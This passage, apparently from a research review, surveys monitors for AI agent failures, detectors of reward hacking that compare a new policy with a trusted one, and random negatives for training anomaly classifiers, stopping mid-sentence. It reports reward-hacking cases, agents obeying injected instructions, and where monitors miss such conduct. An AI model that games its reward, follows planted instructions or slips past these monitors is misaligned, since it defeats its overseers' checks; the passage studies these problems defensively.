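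Length is an unreliable sign of failure. The failed airline runs were longer than the successful ones, while the failed retail runs were slightly shorter. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that 19 coding agents all took more steps on harder tasks, and that the link between length and failure reversed depending on whether the agent or the task was held fixed. Some robot benchmarks end an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, so failures last longer by design. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), four failure detectors scored only 0.44 to 0.63 when they were given an opening of the same short length from every attempt, which hid the attempt's final length.

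The mix of tasks can inflate an AUROC too. Llama succeeded in 46 of 200 airline runs but only 18 of 460 retail runs. A rule that gave all retail runs the same score and all airline runs a lower one would rank 20,332 of the 38,144 pairs of failed and successful runs correctly and tie on 15,040. With each tie counted as half, its AUROC is 0.73, higher than the step counter's. This can't explain the activation score's result, because that score did equally well within each domain.

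A monitor's AUROC could still partly reflect differences in difficulty between individual tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A score based only on these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but 0.5 within each task, because it is the same for every attempt at a task. On 80,036 coding runs, a score of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.945.

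They also trained classifiers on activations from the first ten turns of coding runs. These classifiers scored about 0.51, close to guessing, at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. With all tasks pooled, three simple measures of length predicted failure better than the best activation classifier, but within tasks they too fell to 0.50. Since the classifiers saw only the start of each run, a monitor that scores complete runs might do better. SILENT-Bench could help settle this, because its 660 runs include four attempts at each of 165 tasks. The published AUROCs pool the tasks within each domain, so they don't show how well the activation score would perform within tasks.

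Activation scores did much worse than a crude baseline at finding the step where a run went wrong. On 110 failed retail runs, the step with the highest activation score matched the labelled step 12% of the time, while the last step matched it 96% of the time. When the error is an omission, the label by convention marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end.

### Failures that stay close to normal

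Many of the failed runs contained a visible sign of trouble, such as a tool call that returned an error. When Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with a tool error from a pool of old and new runs, 73 failures and 62 successes remained. On these runs, the activation score had an AUROC of 0.624, with a confidence interval from 0.523 to 0.720. A company would most want such a monitor for failures without tool errors, since a simple check for errors would find many of the others.

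Confident wrong answers were also generally harder to detect than early stops. In seven tests with maths problems and questions about financial tables, the monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81. In three of them, transcript length predicted wrong answers at least as well as the monitor did. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a wrong answer shifts the activations less than stopping early does.

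More capable agents may fail in less obvious ways. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models using features of their visible behaviour, such as message lengths and repeated actions. Within tasks, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. They didn't test activations in this comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings from Llama-3.1-8B carry over to today's agents. Many companies also rent their models through an interface that doesn't expose activations, so they couldn't use this score.

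Most alerts would be false if failures were rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculated this for a version of the monitor that combines the activation score with tool errors and the text score. At a threshold that 10% of trusted runs exceed, it flagged 63% of the failures in the earlier set of 165 runs. Its precision was 98%, but only because 87% of those runs had failed. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. At the 1% failure rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 105 alerts, of which 6 would be real failures. They therefore recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review, not as a replacement for that review.

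### Would labelled failures help?

On the same 165 runs, Naagarajan and Streif tested whether failure labels would improve the combined monitor. Its AUROC was 0.859 with equal weights for the three scores and 0.862 with weights tuned on labelled runs.

This is a weak test of what labels can do, because the labels only adjusted the balance between three existing scores. A classifier trained directly on labelled activations reached 0.793, about equal to the 0.781 that the unlabelled activation score reached on these runs when the reference did not include the trusted runs being scored. The activation score's higher figure of 0.842 comes from a reference that did include them. The classifier also had only 21 successes to learn from, whereas a working product would have plenty of successes and few failures.

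Labels were more useful when there were more of them. Advani trained simple word-frequency classifiers on *τ²-Bench* runs from a collection of 616 false claims of success and 8,146 real successes. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not in the training data. With that many examples, a classifier can learn which features of a run matter.

The experiment provides very little evidence about whether the monitor catches harmful actions. Only 66 of the 596 failures were harmful, even in the narrow sense of making the goal unreachable. The overall AUROC of 0.787 is an average over all failures, so it could result from an AUROC of 0.82 on the omissions and 0.5, no better than guessing, on the harmful actions.

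In the earlier set, the activation score did better on 82 failures in which the agent had called a tool that changes data (0.902) than on 62 in which it had given up (0.763). That result may not hold for harmful changes, because some of those calls changed nothing. In one, the agent tried to exchange items from an order with the made-up number #W0000000, and the database returned an error. An agent that refunds a real order to the wrong person would make a much more ordinary call.

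Labels can matter a lot when the harm comes from an attack. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) studied 240 runs in which an agent had read malicious instructions. The agent obeyed them with an unsafe tool call in 141 of these runs. Sinha first trained a classifier on activations to separate the unsafe runs from all others, including runs without an attack. It perfectly separated harmless runs with an attack from harmless runs without one, but its AUROC for predicting which attacked runs would turn unsafe was only 0.67. It had mostly learned to recognise that the agent had seen an attack. Training the same kind of classifier only on attacked runs, labelled by whether the agent obeyed, raised the AUROC to 0.76. A second kind of classifier reached 0.85, as did one that used only the visible text.

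A monitor built from successful runs that contained no attacks would probably share the weakness of Sinha's first classifier and flag many runs in which the agent behaved well, because malicious instructions are unusual whether or not the agent follows them.

A few labelled examples of bad behaviour may help. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained activation classifiers on one to ten bad examples and hundreds of normal ones. Using hundreds of normal examples, instead of only as many as the bad ones, raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. But the tasks were recognising spam and dishonest answers, which are probably easier to detect than a harmful sequence of tool calls.

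Labels only cover kinds of harm that somebody has already found. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether measuring distance from normal behaviour helps detect other kinds. They trained a classifier on safe and unsafe conversations, leaving out seven kinds of misbehaviour, and tested it on those seven. At a 1% false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations, it caught 38.8% of the misbehaviour on average. Adding a measure of distance from the safe training conversations raised this to 44.8%. The measure is similar to Naagarajan and Streif's, but also accounts for how the activations vary together.

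Recall stayed low where the classifier was already weakest, rising from 2.8% to 8.5% for assistants that concealed their tool calls and from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code. The distance also caused the combined monitor to flag 98.4% of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference cut that rate to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%.

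## Can comparison with a trusted policy expose a misaligned one?

The monitors described so far look for bad runs by an agent that usually behaves well. When the shop replaces its agent with a new version, it has to decide whether the new version's whole policy is acceptable. If the shop still has last year's version as a trusted policy, it can put both versions in the same situations and measure how differently they act.

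*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) turned this comparison into a benchmark called Polynomaly. Its agents are small neural networks that learn in simulators by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour actions that raise it. The reward is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. An agent that raises the proxy while doing worse at the real aim is *reward hacking*.

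### The Polynomaly benchmark

In one traffic simulator, the policy controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, but the stopped cars did not complete their commutes.

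In a COVID simulator, the policy tightens, keeps or relaxes social-distancing rules each day. The faulty reward left out the political damage the rules could do. Larger networks tightened the rules before intensive-care wards filled up, which kept both illness and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because strict rules without visible illness could cause unrest, though some governments might consider it an improvement.

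For four of the nine faulty rewards in the study, behaviour changed abruptly once the networks passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues wanted a detector because the behaviour of smaller networks gave little warning of these changes.

Polynomaly has five tasks, each with 10 to 23 policies of different sizes. One of the researchers labelled policies acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably makes the tasks easier than real cases. A small or medium-sized network with acceptable results serves as the trusted policy. The detector can run both the trusted policy and the one being tested, but has no access to the true reward.

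### Distances between policies

The detector lets the unknown policy act. At regular steps, it takes the situation that this policy has reached and compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Suppose that on one day in the COVID simulator they are:

| | Tighten | Keep | Relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Unknown policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Pan and colleagues define the Hellinger distance as follows (textbooks usually call this its square):

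Hellinger distance = ½ × sum over actions of (√p − √q)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two policies' probabilities for an action. The three squared differences are 0.210, 0.120 and 0, so the distance is half their sum, 0.165. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two, which here is 35%, 55% and 10%. For each policy, it sums *p* × log(*p* / average) over the actions, which gives 0.174 for the trusted policy and 0.142 for the unknown one. The divergence is the mean of these, 0.158, out of a maximum of 0.693 with natural logarithms.

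Both measures are symmetric, so swapping the rows of the table doesn't change the distance. It is the same whether the unknown policy tightens the rules too early or the trusted policy reacts too late.

The detector scores a whole policy by either the mean of these distances over all the steps or their range, which is the largest minus the smallest. These two scores can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy differs from the trusted one by 0.165 on 10 days out of 200 and matches it on the rest, while another differs by 0.05 every day. The first has a mean of 0.008 and a range of 0.165, and the second has a mean of 0.05 and a range of 0.

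Pan and colleagues reported these AUROCs:

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, aims wrongly weighted | 7 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, aims wrongly weighted | 9 of 12 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
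| COVID, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector scores below 0.6 on at least one task, and none is best on every task. Both mean distances perform close to chance on the task where cars stop on the ramp. A user who didn't already know which policies were bad couldn't tell which detector to use.

The numbers are also less precise than they look. The bottleneck task has only three acceptable policies, which makes 27 pairs, so 0.889 means the detector ranked 24 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), each at the threshold that maximizes it. All three detectors reach 0.824 on the first merging task, but flagging every policy would give the same score, because 7 of the 10 are problematic.

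The range detector gave the best COVID result. Its F1 score at its best threshold was 0.923, which means that it flagged all six problematic policies and one acceptable one. Combined with the AUROC, this implies that the acceptable policy scored higher than five of the six problematic ones, so a policy can differ greatly from the trusted one and still be acceptable.

### Learning the standard from normal runs

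Polynomaly's detectors need a trusted policy that they can query in any situation. Sometimes only the policy's runs are available. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that learns from normal runs alone, without rewards.

OIL-AD trains a network to predict the normal agent's next action. The network computes a number for each possible action, then converts these numbers into probabilities. OIL-AD treats the numbers as estimates of how good each action is, and uses their average, weighted by the probabilities, to estimate how good the current situation is. In the second half of training, OIL-AD also pushes this estimate to rise during each normal run, on the reasoning that an agent's position should improve as it nears its goal.

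The monitor then gives each stretch of a new run two scores. *Action optimality* measures the gap in estimated value between the best action and the one the agent took. If a taxi at a junction could turn left (worth 5), go straight (4) or turn right (1), going straight leaves a small gap and turning right a large one. *Sequential association* measures whether the situation keeps improving, using the rank correlation between its estimated value and time. Successive values of 2, 3, 5 and 4 give a correlation of 0.8, while a detour with values of 2, 5, 3 and 1 gives −0.4. A standard anomaly-detection algorithm draws a boundary around the scores of normal runs, and OIL-AD flags any stretch whose scores fall outside it.

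Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated moon lander, taxis in the Chinese city of Chengdu and cargo ships off Australia. They created the anomalies themselves:

| Data | Anomaly | Recall | Precision | F1 | Best other method's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Less skilled pilot | 100% | 99.6% | 0.998 | 0.964 |
| Lander | Noisy readings | 99% | 97% | 0.980 | 0.966 |
| Taxis | Detour | 84% | 77% | 0.804 | 0.652 |
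| Taxis | Random moves | 82% | 79% | 0.804 | 0.456 |
| Ships | Detour | 64% | 29% | 0.396 | 0.313 |
| Ships | Noisy readings | 76% | 33% | 0.455 | 0.237 |

OIL-AD beat seven other methods, but about seven in ten of its ship alerts were false. Normal ship runs vary a lot because ships have many possible destinations and no roads to follow, whereas the lander always has the same goal. A customer-service agent's normal behaviour probably varies more than the lander's but less than the ships'. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned every method for the best F1, which requires labelled anomalies.

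All of these anomalies are worse than normal behaviour by construction. The less skilled lander pilots, for example, averaged a reward of 57, against 281 for the normal one. None of the tests includes unusual behaviour that is better than normal, such as a taxi driver taking a newly found shortcut. The network would give that driver's actions low scores, and OIL-AD might well flag them.

### A better policy is different too

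A policy that always does what the trusted policy does cannot outperform it. If the shop's new agent correctly completes returns that the old one handed to a human, the distance between the two policies will be largest at those steps.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that compares a new language model with a trusted one. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network predicts how the two models' scores will differ. The test keeps a measure of evidence that starts at 1 and rises or falls with each batch, depending on how well the prediction holds, and it raises an alert if the measure reaches 20. If the models behave alike, the chance of a false alert is at most 5%, however long the test runs. A tolerance setting lets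 the user ignore small changes.

The test detected versions of Llama 3 that had become more toxic after further training, but it also flagged a change for the better. When the researchers compared Llama 3 with Aya-23, a model that translates much better (0.297 against 0.168 on a standard measure), the test raised an alert in nearly every trial after only 100 samples. The alert doesn't show whether a difference is good or bad. People can judge that for toxicity and translation because they know which end of each scale is good, but, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a reliable scale of this kind for deception.

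### Looking at consequences

New detectors with published scores on Polynomaly are hard to find. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same traffic and COVID simulators, and one for diabetes, to study a related problem. It examined which measure of distance between policies a designer should penalise during training to prevent reward hacking.

Their diabetes example shows why a distance between actions can miss serious harm. A policy that saves money by giving slightly less insulin each time stays close to the trusted policy at every step. The patient's blood sugar nevertheless drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies reach each situation and act in a given way there. The table shows the true reward under each kind of training, where higher (closer to zero) is better:

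| Simulator | Trusted policy | Faulty reward, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Penalising the difference in actions prevented disaster but brought no improvement in the COVID and diabetes simulators. Also penalising the difference in situations achieved 86% of the possible improvement for diabetes, but only 11% for COVID. These results are about training, so they only indirectly support the choice of distance for a detector.

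Laidlaw and colleagues also prove when a different policy must be better. Let *r* be the correlation between the faulty and true rewards while the trusted policy acts, and let *D* be the distance between what the policies do and reach (the chi-squared divergence), which grows quickly when the new policy often enters situations that used to be rare. Then:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

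Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and *D* = 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 1. With *D* = 25, the bound falls to −1.25, so the new policy could be better or worse. The formula can be used to confirm a modest improvement, but not to clear a policy that works very differently from the trusted one. Estimating *r* also requires someone to check true outcomes on the trusted policy's runs.

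In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether reward and distance from a safe policy can together identify the better policy. For four small grid games, they trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and a truly better one. They then scored each policy by "observed reward − λ × distance from the safe policy" and checked whether any weight λ ranked the truly better policy first.

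Such a weight may not exist. Suppose the safe policy earns 5, the better one earns 8 at a distance of 2 from it, and the hacking one earns 20 at a distance of 3. The better policy beats the safe one only if the weight λ is below 1.5, and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 12, so no weight works. In the experiment, a suitable weight existed in only 42 of 160 cases, even though the distance covered situations as well as actions and the weight could differ from case to case.

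Their alternative works during training and evaluates consequences directly. When the agent receives a reward it didn't expect, the method simulates two futures, one in which the agent learns from the experience and one in which it doesn't. It then scores both policies using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Across four grid games and three simulated robots, the final policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

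The method relies mainly on its estimate of value, which the agent first learns from data without any hacking. In five of the seven tasks, a fixed reward model learned from that data did as well without the simulated futures. If the estimate already favours the hack, the method does not prevent it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game that rewards collecting boosts, where the agent circles to collect them and never finishes the race. In another game, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered, and the method succeeded only when the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the plants' real state.

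An older experiment also monitored the consequences of actions, with weaker results. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) simulated a drone that uses 2% of its battery to move clockwise and 1% to move the other way. It should move clockwise 10% of the time, so a successful move uses 1.1% on average. A fault that raises the share to 90% increases this to 1.9%. The monitor detected the fault by comparing battery use since the last charge with the expected amount, without storing a log. But it also treats unexpectedly low use as an anomaly, so a more efficient drone could trigger it. The researchers also say that simple rules worked better in their tests.

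### Looking at the direction of the difference

A distance between two policies discards information about what has changed. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover this information for language models by inferring the reward that would explain the shift from the old model to the new one. If the new model is ten times as likely to give a response, the method raises that response's inferred reward by ln 10, or about 2.3, and it lowers the reward for responses that have become rarer.

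The old and new models' probabilities for long responses are hard to compute for every case, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the new model's response from among four by the old model. They then split the network's score into features, such as needless caveats or repetition, and look for those that are unusually strong in known examples of hacking. Scoring responses by the strength of these features detected hacking with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the faulty reward. The comparison between models shows only what the new model does more often, so the method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to learn which changes are bad.

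The distance measure can also be built from human preferences. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model on human choices between responses and made it discard information that didn't help predict those choices. In the model's internal representation, hacked responses lay far from those of the original language model, while normal responses from the newly trained model stayed close. This is the best evidence here that distance can separate hacking from ordinary improvement. However, GPT-4 labelled which responses were hacked, and the experiments covered only single responses, so they didn't test whether the method works when an agent's small departures add up over many steps.

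Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, study the direction in which training changes a model's parameters. In a preliminary study with a small model and maths problems, the main direction stayed fairly constant during clean training, with a similarity of about 0.8 between an early and a later checkpoint. The similarity was about 0.2 lower during training that led to hacking. Restricting updates to directions from a short period of clean training kept the true reward above 0.5 after two passes through the data, by which point it had fallen to 0 under ordinary training. The restricted model also reached a slightly higher peak, so the restriction didn't prevent improvement. However, this approach needs access to the training process.

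### When the record fits both explanations

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a limit on all methods that rely only on the training record, which consists of the prompts, the responses, the rewards from an automatic checker and the updates to the model. If the same record could result either from correct rewarded answers or from some wrong ones that the checker missed, a monitor that uses only the record must behave identically in both cases. Its chance of detecting reward hacking in the second case therefore equals its chance of a false alarm in the first.

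To do better, a monitor needs evidence from outside the record. For programming agents, this can come from tests that the agent never sees. A program that cheats should pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in coding, found almost no hacks that passed every hidden test when the problem was unambiguous. Some hacks also failed the visible tests, so checking only the solutions that pass the visible tests would miss some attempts to cheat. For the shop, the equivalent of a hidden test would be asking a sample of customers whether they had agreed to their returns.

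## Can random behaviour serve as negatives for training a monitor?

A classifier needs examples of two classes, but most companies have only a baseline log. Recorded attacks are scarce, and checking outcomes takes people's time. Random behaviour is much easier to generate. In a simulated copy of the shop, a program that picks tools at random could produce a million runs overnight, which makes them an appealing choice for the second class.

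Random behaviour can serve as training data in two ways, which give it opposite labels. A team with a baseline log can use it as examples of abnormal behaviour, while a team with a few recorded attacks can use it as harmless examples for the classifier to compare the attacks with.

### Separating normal actions from random ones

Suppose the agent has 20 tools. The shop takes 1,000 calls from its baseline log and generates another 1,000 with a random policy that chooses each tool equally often. If the email tool accounts for 10% of the baseline calls, the training data contains 100 email calls from the baseline and about 50 from the random policy. A classifier given only the tool's name should assign an email call a 100/150 chance, or 67%, of coming from the baseline.

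In general, if *b* is an action's probability in the baseline and *r* is its probability under the random policy, equal amounts of data give:

ideal output = b / (b + r)

With 20 equally likely tools, *r* is always 0.05:

| Tool's share of baseline calls | Calculation | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.051 | 0.02 |

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved the general result. They measure how concentrated normal data is at a point by comparing it with a reference distribution, which here is the random policy. The density at a point is the ratio *b*/*r*, and a point is anomalous if its density is at or below a threshold ρ. If a share *s* of the training data is normal, the ideal output becomes:

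s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × r)

This is above one half exactly when *b*/*r* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. A classifier that separates normal data from reference data therefore recovers the region where normal data is dense, and the mix of the two determines the threshold. With equal amounts, the classifier accepts any tool the agent uses more often than it would by chance. With twice as much random data as baseline data, the threshold is 2 and the email tool lies on the boundary.

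Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent email a customer's address to a stranger. The agent uses the ordinary email tool, so the classifier outputs 0.67 and the email passes. The training worked as intended, since emails are a normal part of the agent's work. Showing the classifier the recipient's email address might not help much, because the shop emails new customers every day.

For tool names, the classifier does no better than counting. Since *r* is the same for every tool, the classifier's output increases with *b*, so it ranks the tools exactly as a table of frequencies would. A trained network could only do better where counting doesn't work, such as on free text or long histories that never repeat exactly.

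The choice of random policy also helps define what counts as an anomaly. Suppose that 1% of the shop's refunds are between $1,000 and $1,100. If the random policy picks amounts evenly up to $10,000, it also puts 1% of its refunds in that range, and the output is 0.5. If it picks amounts from the shop's price list instead, perhaps only 0.1% fall in that range, and the output is 0.91. Steinwart and colleagues point out that the common assumption that anomalies are equally likely everywhere is also a choice of reference.

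They also work out that the ideal reference for finding hidden attacks in unlabelled data is the distribution of the attacks themselves. The monitor should then flag an action when its frequency in all traffic, divided by its frequency among attacks, is at most twice the base rate of attacks. If 1% of actions are harmful, the threshold is 0.02, because at that ratio half of such actions are harmful. A random policy is probably a poor guess at this distribution, since attackers don't choose tools at random.

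Steinwart and colleagues tested their method on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised as 12 numbers for each hour. They measured how small a region could contain most of the normal traffic. A classifier trained against uniform random points found a region about as small as the best alternative did, and much smaller than the one found by a standard method that learned from normal data alone. They did not measure how many intrusions the classifier would catch.

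### Random runs are too easy to recognise

The theorem describes what a classifier would learn from unlimited data. With limited data, what the classifier learns depends on whether the random examples fall near the boundary between normal and abnormal behaviour, and for long runs they hardly ever do.

Almost all of the million random runs would be obvious nonsense. With 20 tools, there are 64 million possible sequences of six calls. Suppose the baseline log contains 1,000 different ones. Each has 114 neighbours that differ in a single call, so at most 114,000 sequences are one call away from a logged one. A random run has less than a 1 in 500 chance of being one of these, even before checking whether its arguments make sense.

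Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) make the same point about uniform noise in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. They call it particularly ineffective in high dimensions because filling the space would take massive amounts of it. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how a classifier trained to separate images from noise can become very accurate without learning anything meaningful about images, after which its parameters practically stop changing.

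In the shop, the equivalent shortcut would be error messages. A random policy makes up order numbers, so its database lookups keep producing "order not found" errors. A classifier that treats every run with several such errors as random would score almost perfectly in training without learning anything about whether customers confirm their returns.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this problem the density chasm. They measured the gap between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(*b*/*r*) over baseline data. Their classifiers usually estimated the ratio well when this divergence was below about 20 and often very badly when it was much larger. In one test, they compared a very narrow bell curve with a wide one, using a model that had the right form and only one parameter to learn. With 10,000 samples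 the estimate was still far from the correct value, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

An agent's run can reach this limit quickly. If the agent's next tool is fully predictable and the random policy has 20 to choose from, each call adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the divergence, so seven calls add about 21. Arguments add more. In the lamp return, the lookup and the return must use the same four-digit order number. Matching it by chance adds another 9.2, which brings the total for the three calls to about 18. Real agents are less predictable, which lowers these figures, but their arguments are usually longer than four digits.

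A monitor has to rank runs that all look fairly competent, and will never have to tell a real agent from a random one. It therefore needs good estimates of the density ratio, not just high training accuracy. A classifier trained on real and random behaviour separated by a density chasm gives unreliable rankings of competent runs.

To remedy this, Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of datasets that leads gradually from one distribution to the other. They train a classifier on each neighbouring pair and multiply the estimated ratios. For data made of discrete parts, such as words, they create the intermediate examples by replacing more and more parts of a real example with parts of a reference one. A shop could try this by replacing one call in each baseline run with a random call, then two, then four. The runs with one replacement would be much more informative than fully random ones, but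 the shop would then be constructing failures rather than just letting a random policy act.

### Why random photographs worked

Experiments with images seem to contradict all this. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors on normal data plus a large collection of unrelated real data, and found that this made them better at spotting kinds of anomaly that were in neither. For example, a detector trained with photographs of house numbers as normal data and ordinary photographs as outliers could also detect emojis.

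This approach also worked for text. In one experiment, a network sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and low confidence in its answer counted as a sign of an anomaly. Training it to give low-confidence answers for Wikipedia sentences raised its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.827 to 0.977. At a threshold that caught 90% of the anomalies, the false-positive rate fell from 42% to 5%.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* that a classifier can learn to detect anomalies from a small number of random outliers. They used photographs of 30 kinds of object and treated one kind at a time as normal. They trained an ordinary classifier to separate the normal kind, such as airplanes, from random photographs, then tested whether it could separate airplanes from the other 29 kinds, none of which appeared among the random photographs.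 With the full collection of random photographs, the average AUROC was 0.977, compared with 0.857 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Training with 64 random photographs was enough to beat that method.

In a follow-up, Liznerski and colleagues compared the classifier with a stronger method, which had an AUROC of 0.916. The classifier needed about 256 outlier photographs to beat it. The outliers didn't have to be very varied, since a network trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things other than cars.

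There are good reasons to doubt that a few dozen random runs can represent everything that isn't normal work, even if a few dozen random photographs can represent everything that isn't an airplane.

A random tool call is put together by chance, but a random photograph shows real objects, with the same kinds of edges, textures and lighting as the normal photographs. The classifier therefore has to learn something about airplanes to tell them apart. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new anomalies.

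When Ruff and colleagues blurred their 64 outliers even slightly, detection became much worse. They concluded that natural images are informative because they contain detail at several scales, and blurring removes the finest. Another explanation is that only the outliers were blurred, so the classifier could separate the two groups by sharpness alone. Either way, the outliers became less useful once they differed from normal images in an obvious and irrelevant way, as random tool calls do from real ones.

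The agent equivalent of a random photograph would be a competent run by someone else's agent, such as one that books flights. The run would have a purpose, and its calls would have valid arguments and follow from earlier results. Wikipedia sentences are similar outliers because they are coherent text rather than randomly chosen words.

Even natural outliers don't help much when the anomalies are subtle. Liznerski and colleagues tested photographs of manufactured items, such as screws and bottles, where the anomalies were small defects. With random photographs as outliers, an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.66, and a method that also pulls the normal examples close together had about 0.70. The best specialised method reached about 0.99. A return filed without the customer's approval is more like one of these small defects than like a photograph of an unrelated object.

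The choice of outliers also matters a lot when there are few. With one outlier image per class, the ordinary classifier's average AUROC was 0.755 with the best images a search found and 0.263 with the worst. Since 0.263 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, a badly chosen negative can train a classifier to score anomalies as more normal than normal examples.

Random negatives look more promising for simple summaries of behaviour. In *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to separate normal data from uniform random points, without any real attacks, and did better than other methods on some previously unseen network attacks. They stress that the random points are meant only to help the network find the edge of the normal region, not to resemble attacks. An earlier project that they describe used 30 to 60 times as many random points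 as normal ones. This is practical if each run is summarised as a dozen numbers, such as the number of calls made and the amount refunded, but such a summary leaves out most of what the agent did.

### Placing random actions in real situations

A whole random run differs from a normal one in both its actions and the situations they lead to. To reach a return, the random policy must find a customer, look up an order and then choose the return tool. With 20 tools, it has a 1 in 8,000 chance of making those calls in its first three attempts, even with all the arguments supplied. So its runs contain almost no examples of what a competent agent should avoid once an order is open.

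A classifier can therefore cheat by looking at the situation and ignoring the action. If the training data includes situations, the ideal output depends on how often each policy reaches them:

ideal output = (baseline visits × b) / (baseline visits × b + random visits × r)

Here *b* and *r* are the probabilities of the action once the agent is in that situation. Suppose the random policy reaches an open, confirmed order one-thousandth as often as the real agent does. The action with a baseline probability of 0.001 should look very suspicious, and it scored 0.02 before. Its score is now 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001 × 0.05), or 0.95. The classifier treats the action as normal because the random policy so rarely reaches that situation.

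The shop can avoid this by taking a situation from its baseline log, keeping the agent's real next action as a normal example, and drawing a random action for the same situation as a negative. Each situation then appears equally often under both policies, so the visit frequencies cancel out and the score returns to 0.02. The random action never has to run, so it can't issue an accidental refund. But without running it, the shop can't see what it would have led to, so this method only produces negatives that are one step long.

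The best evidence for this design comes from robotics. In *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) wanted to find one expert's runs in a large, mixed collection. They started with a small set of that expert's runs, typically 0.4% of the size of the collection. For negatives, they used mismatched situations and actions. Some paired a real situation with a random action, some paired it with a real action from a different moment or source, and some used random situations.

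On average, the classifier sorted 99.6% of runs correctly across simulated walking robots and both simulated and real robots that pushed or lifted a cube. It also told apart two experts that performed about equally well but behaved differently, with at least 99% accuracy. So a classifier trained on artificial negatives can learn much more than how to tell competent behaviour from random behaviour.

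Several details of the method matter for anyone who wants to copy it:

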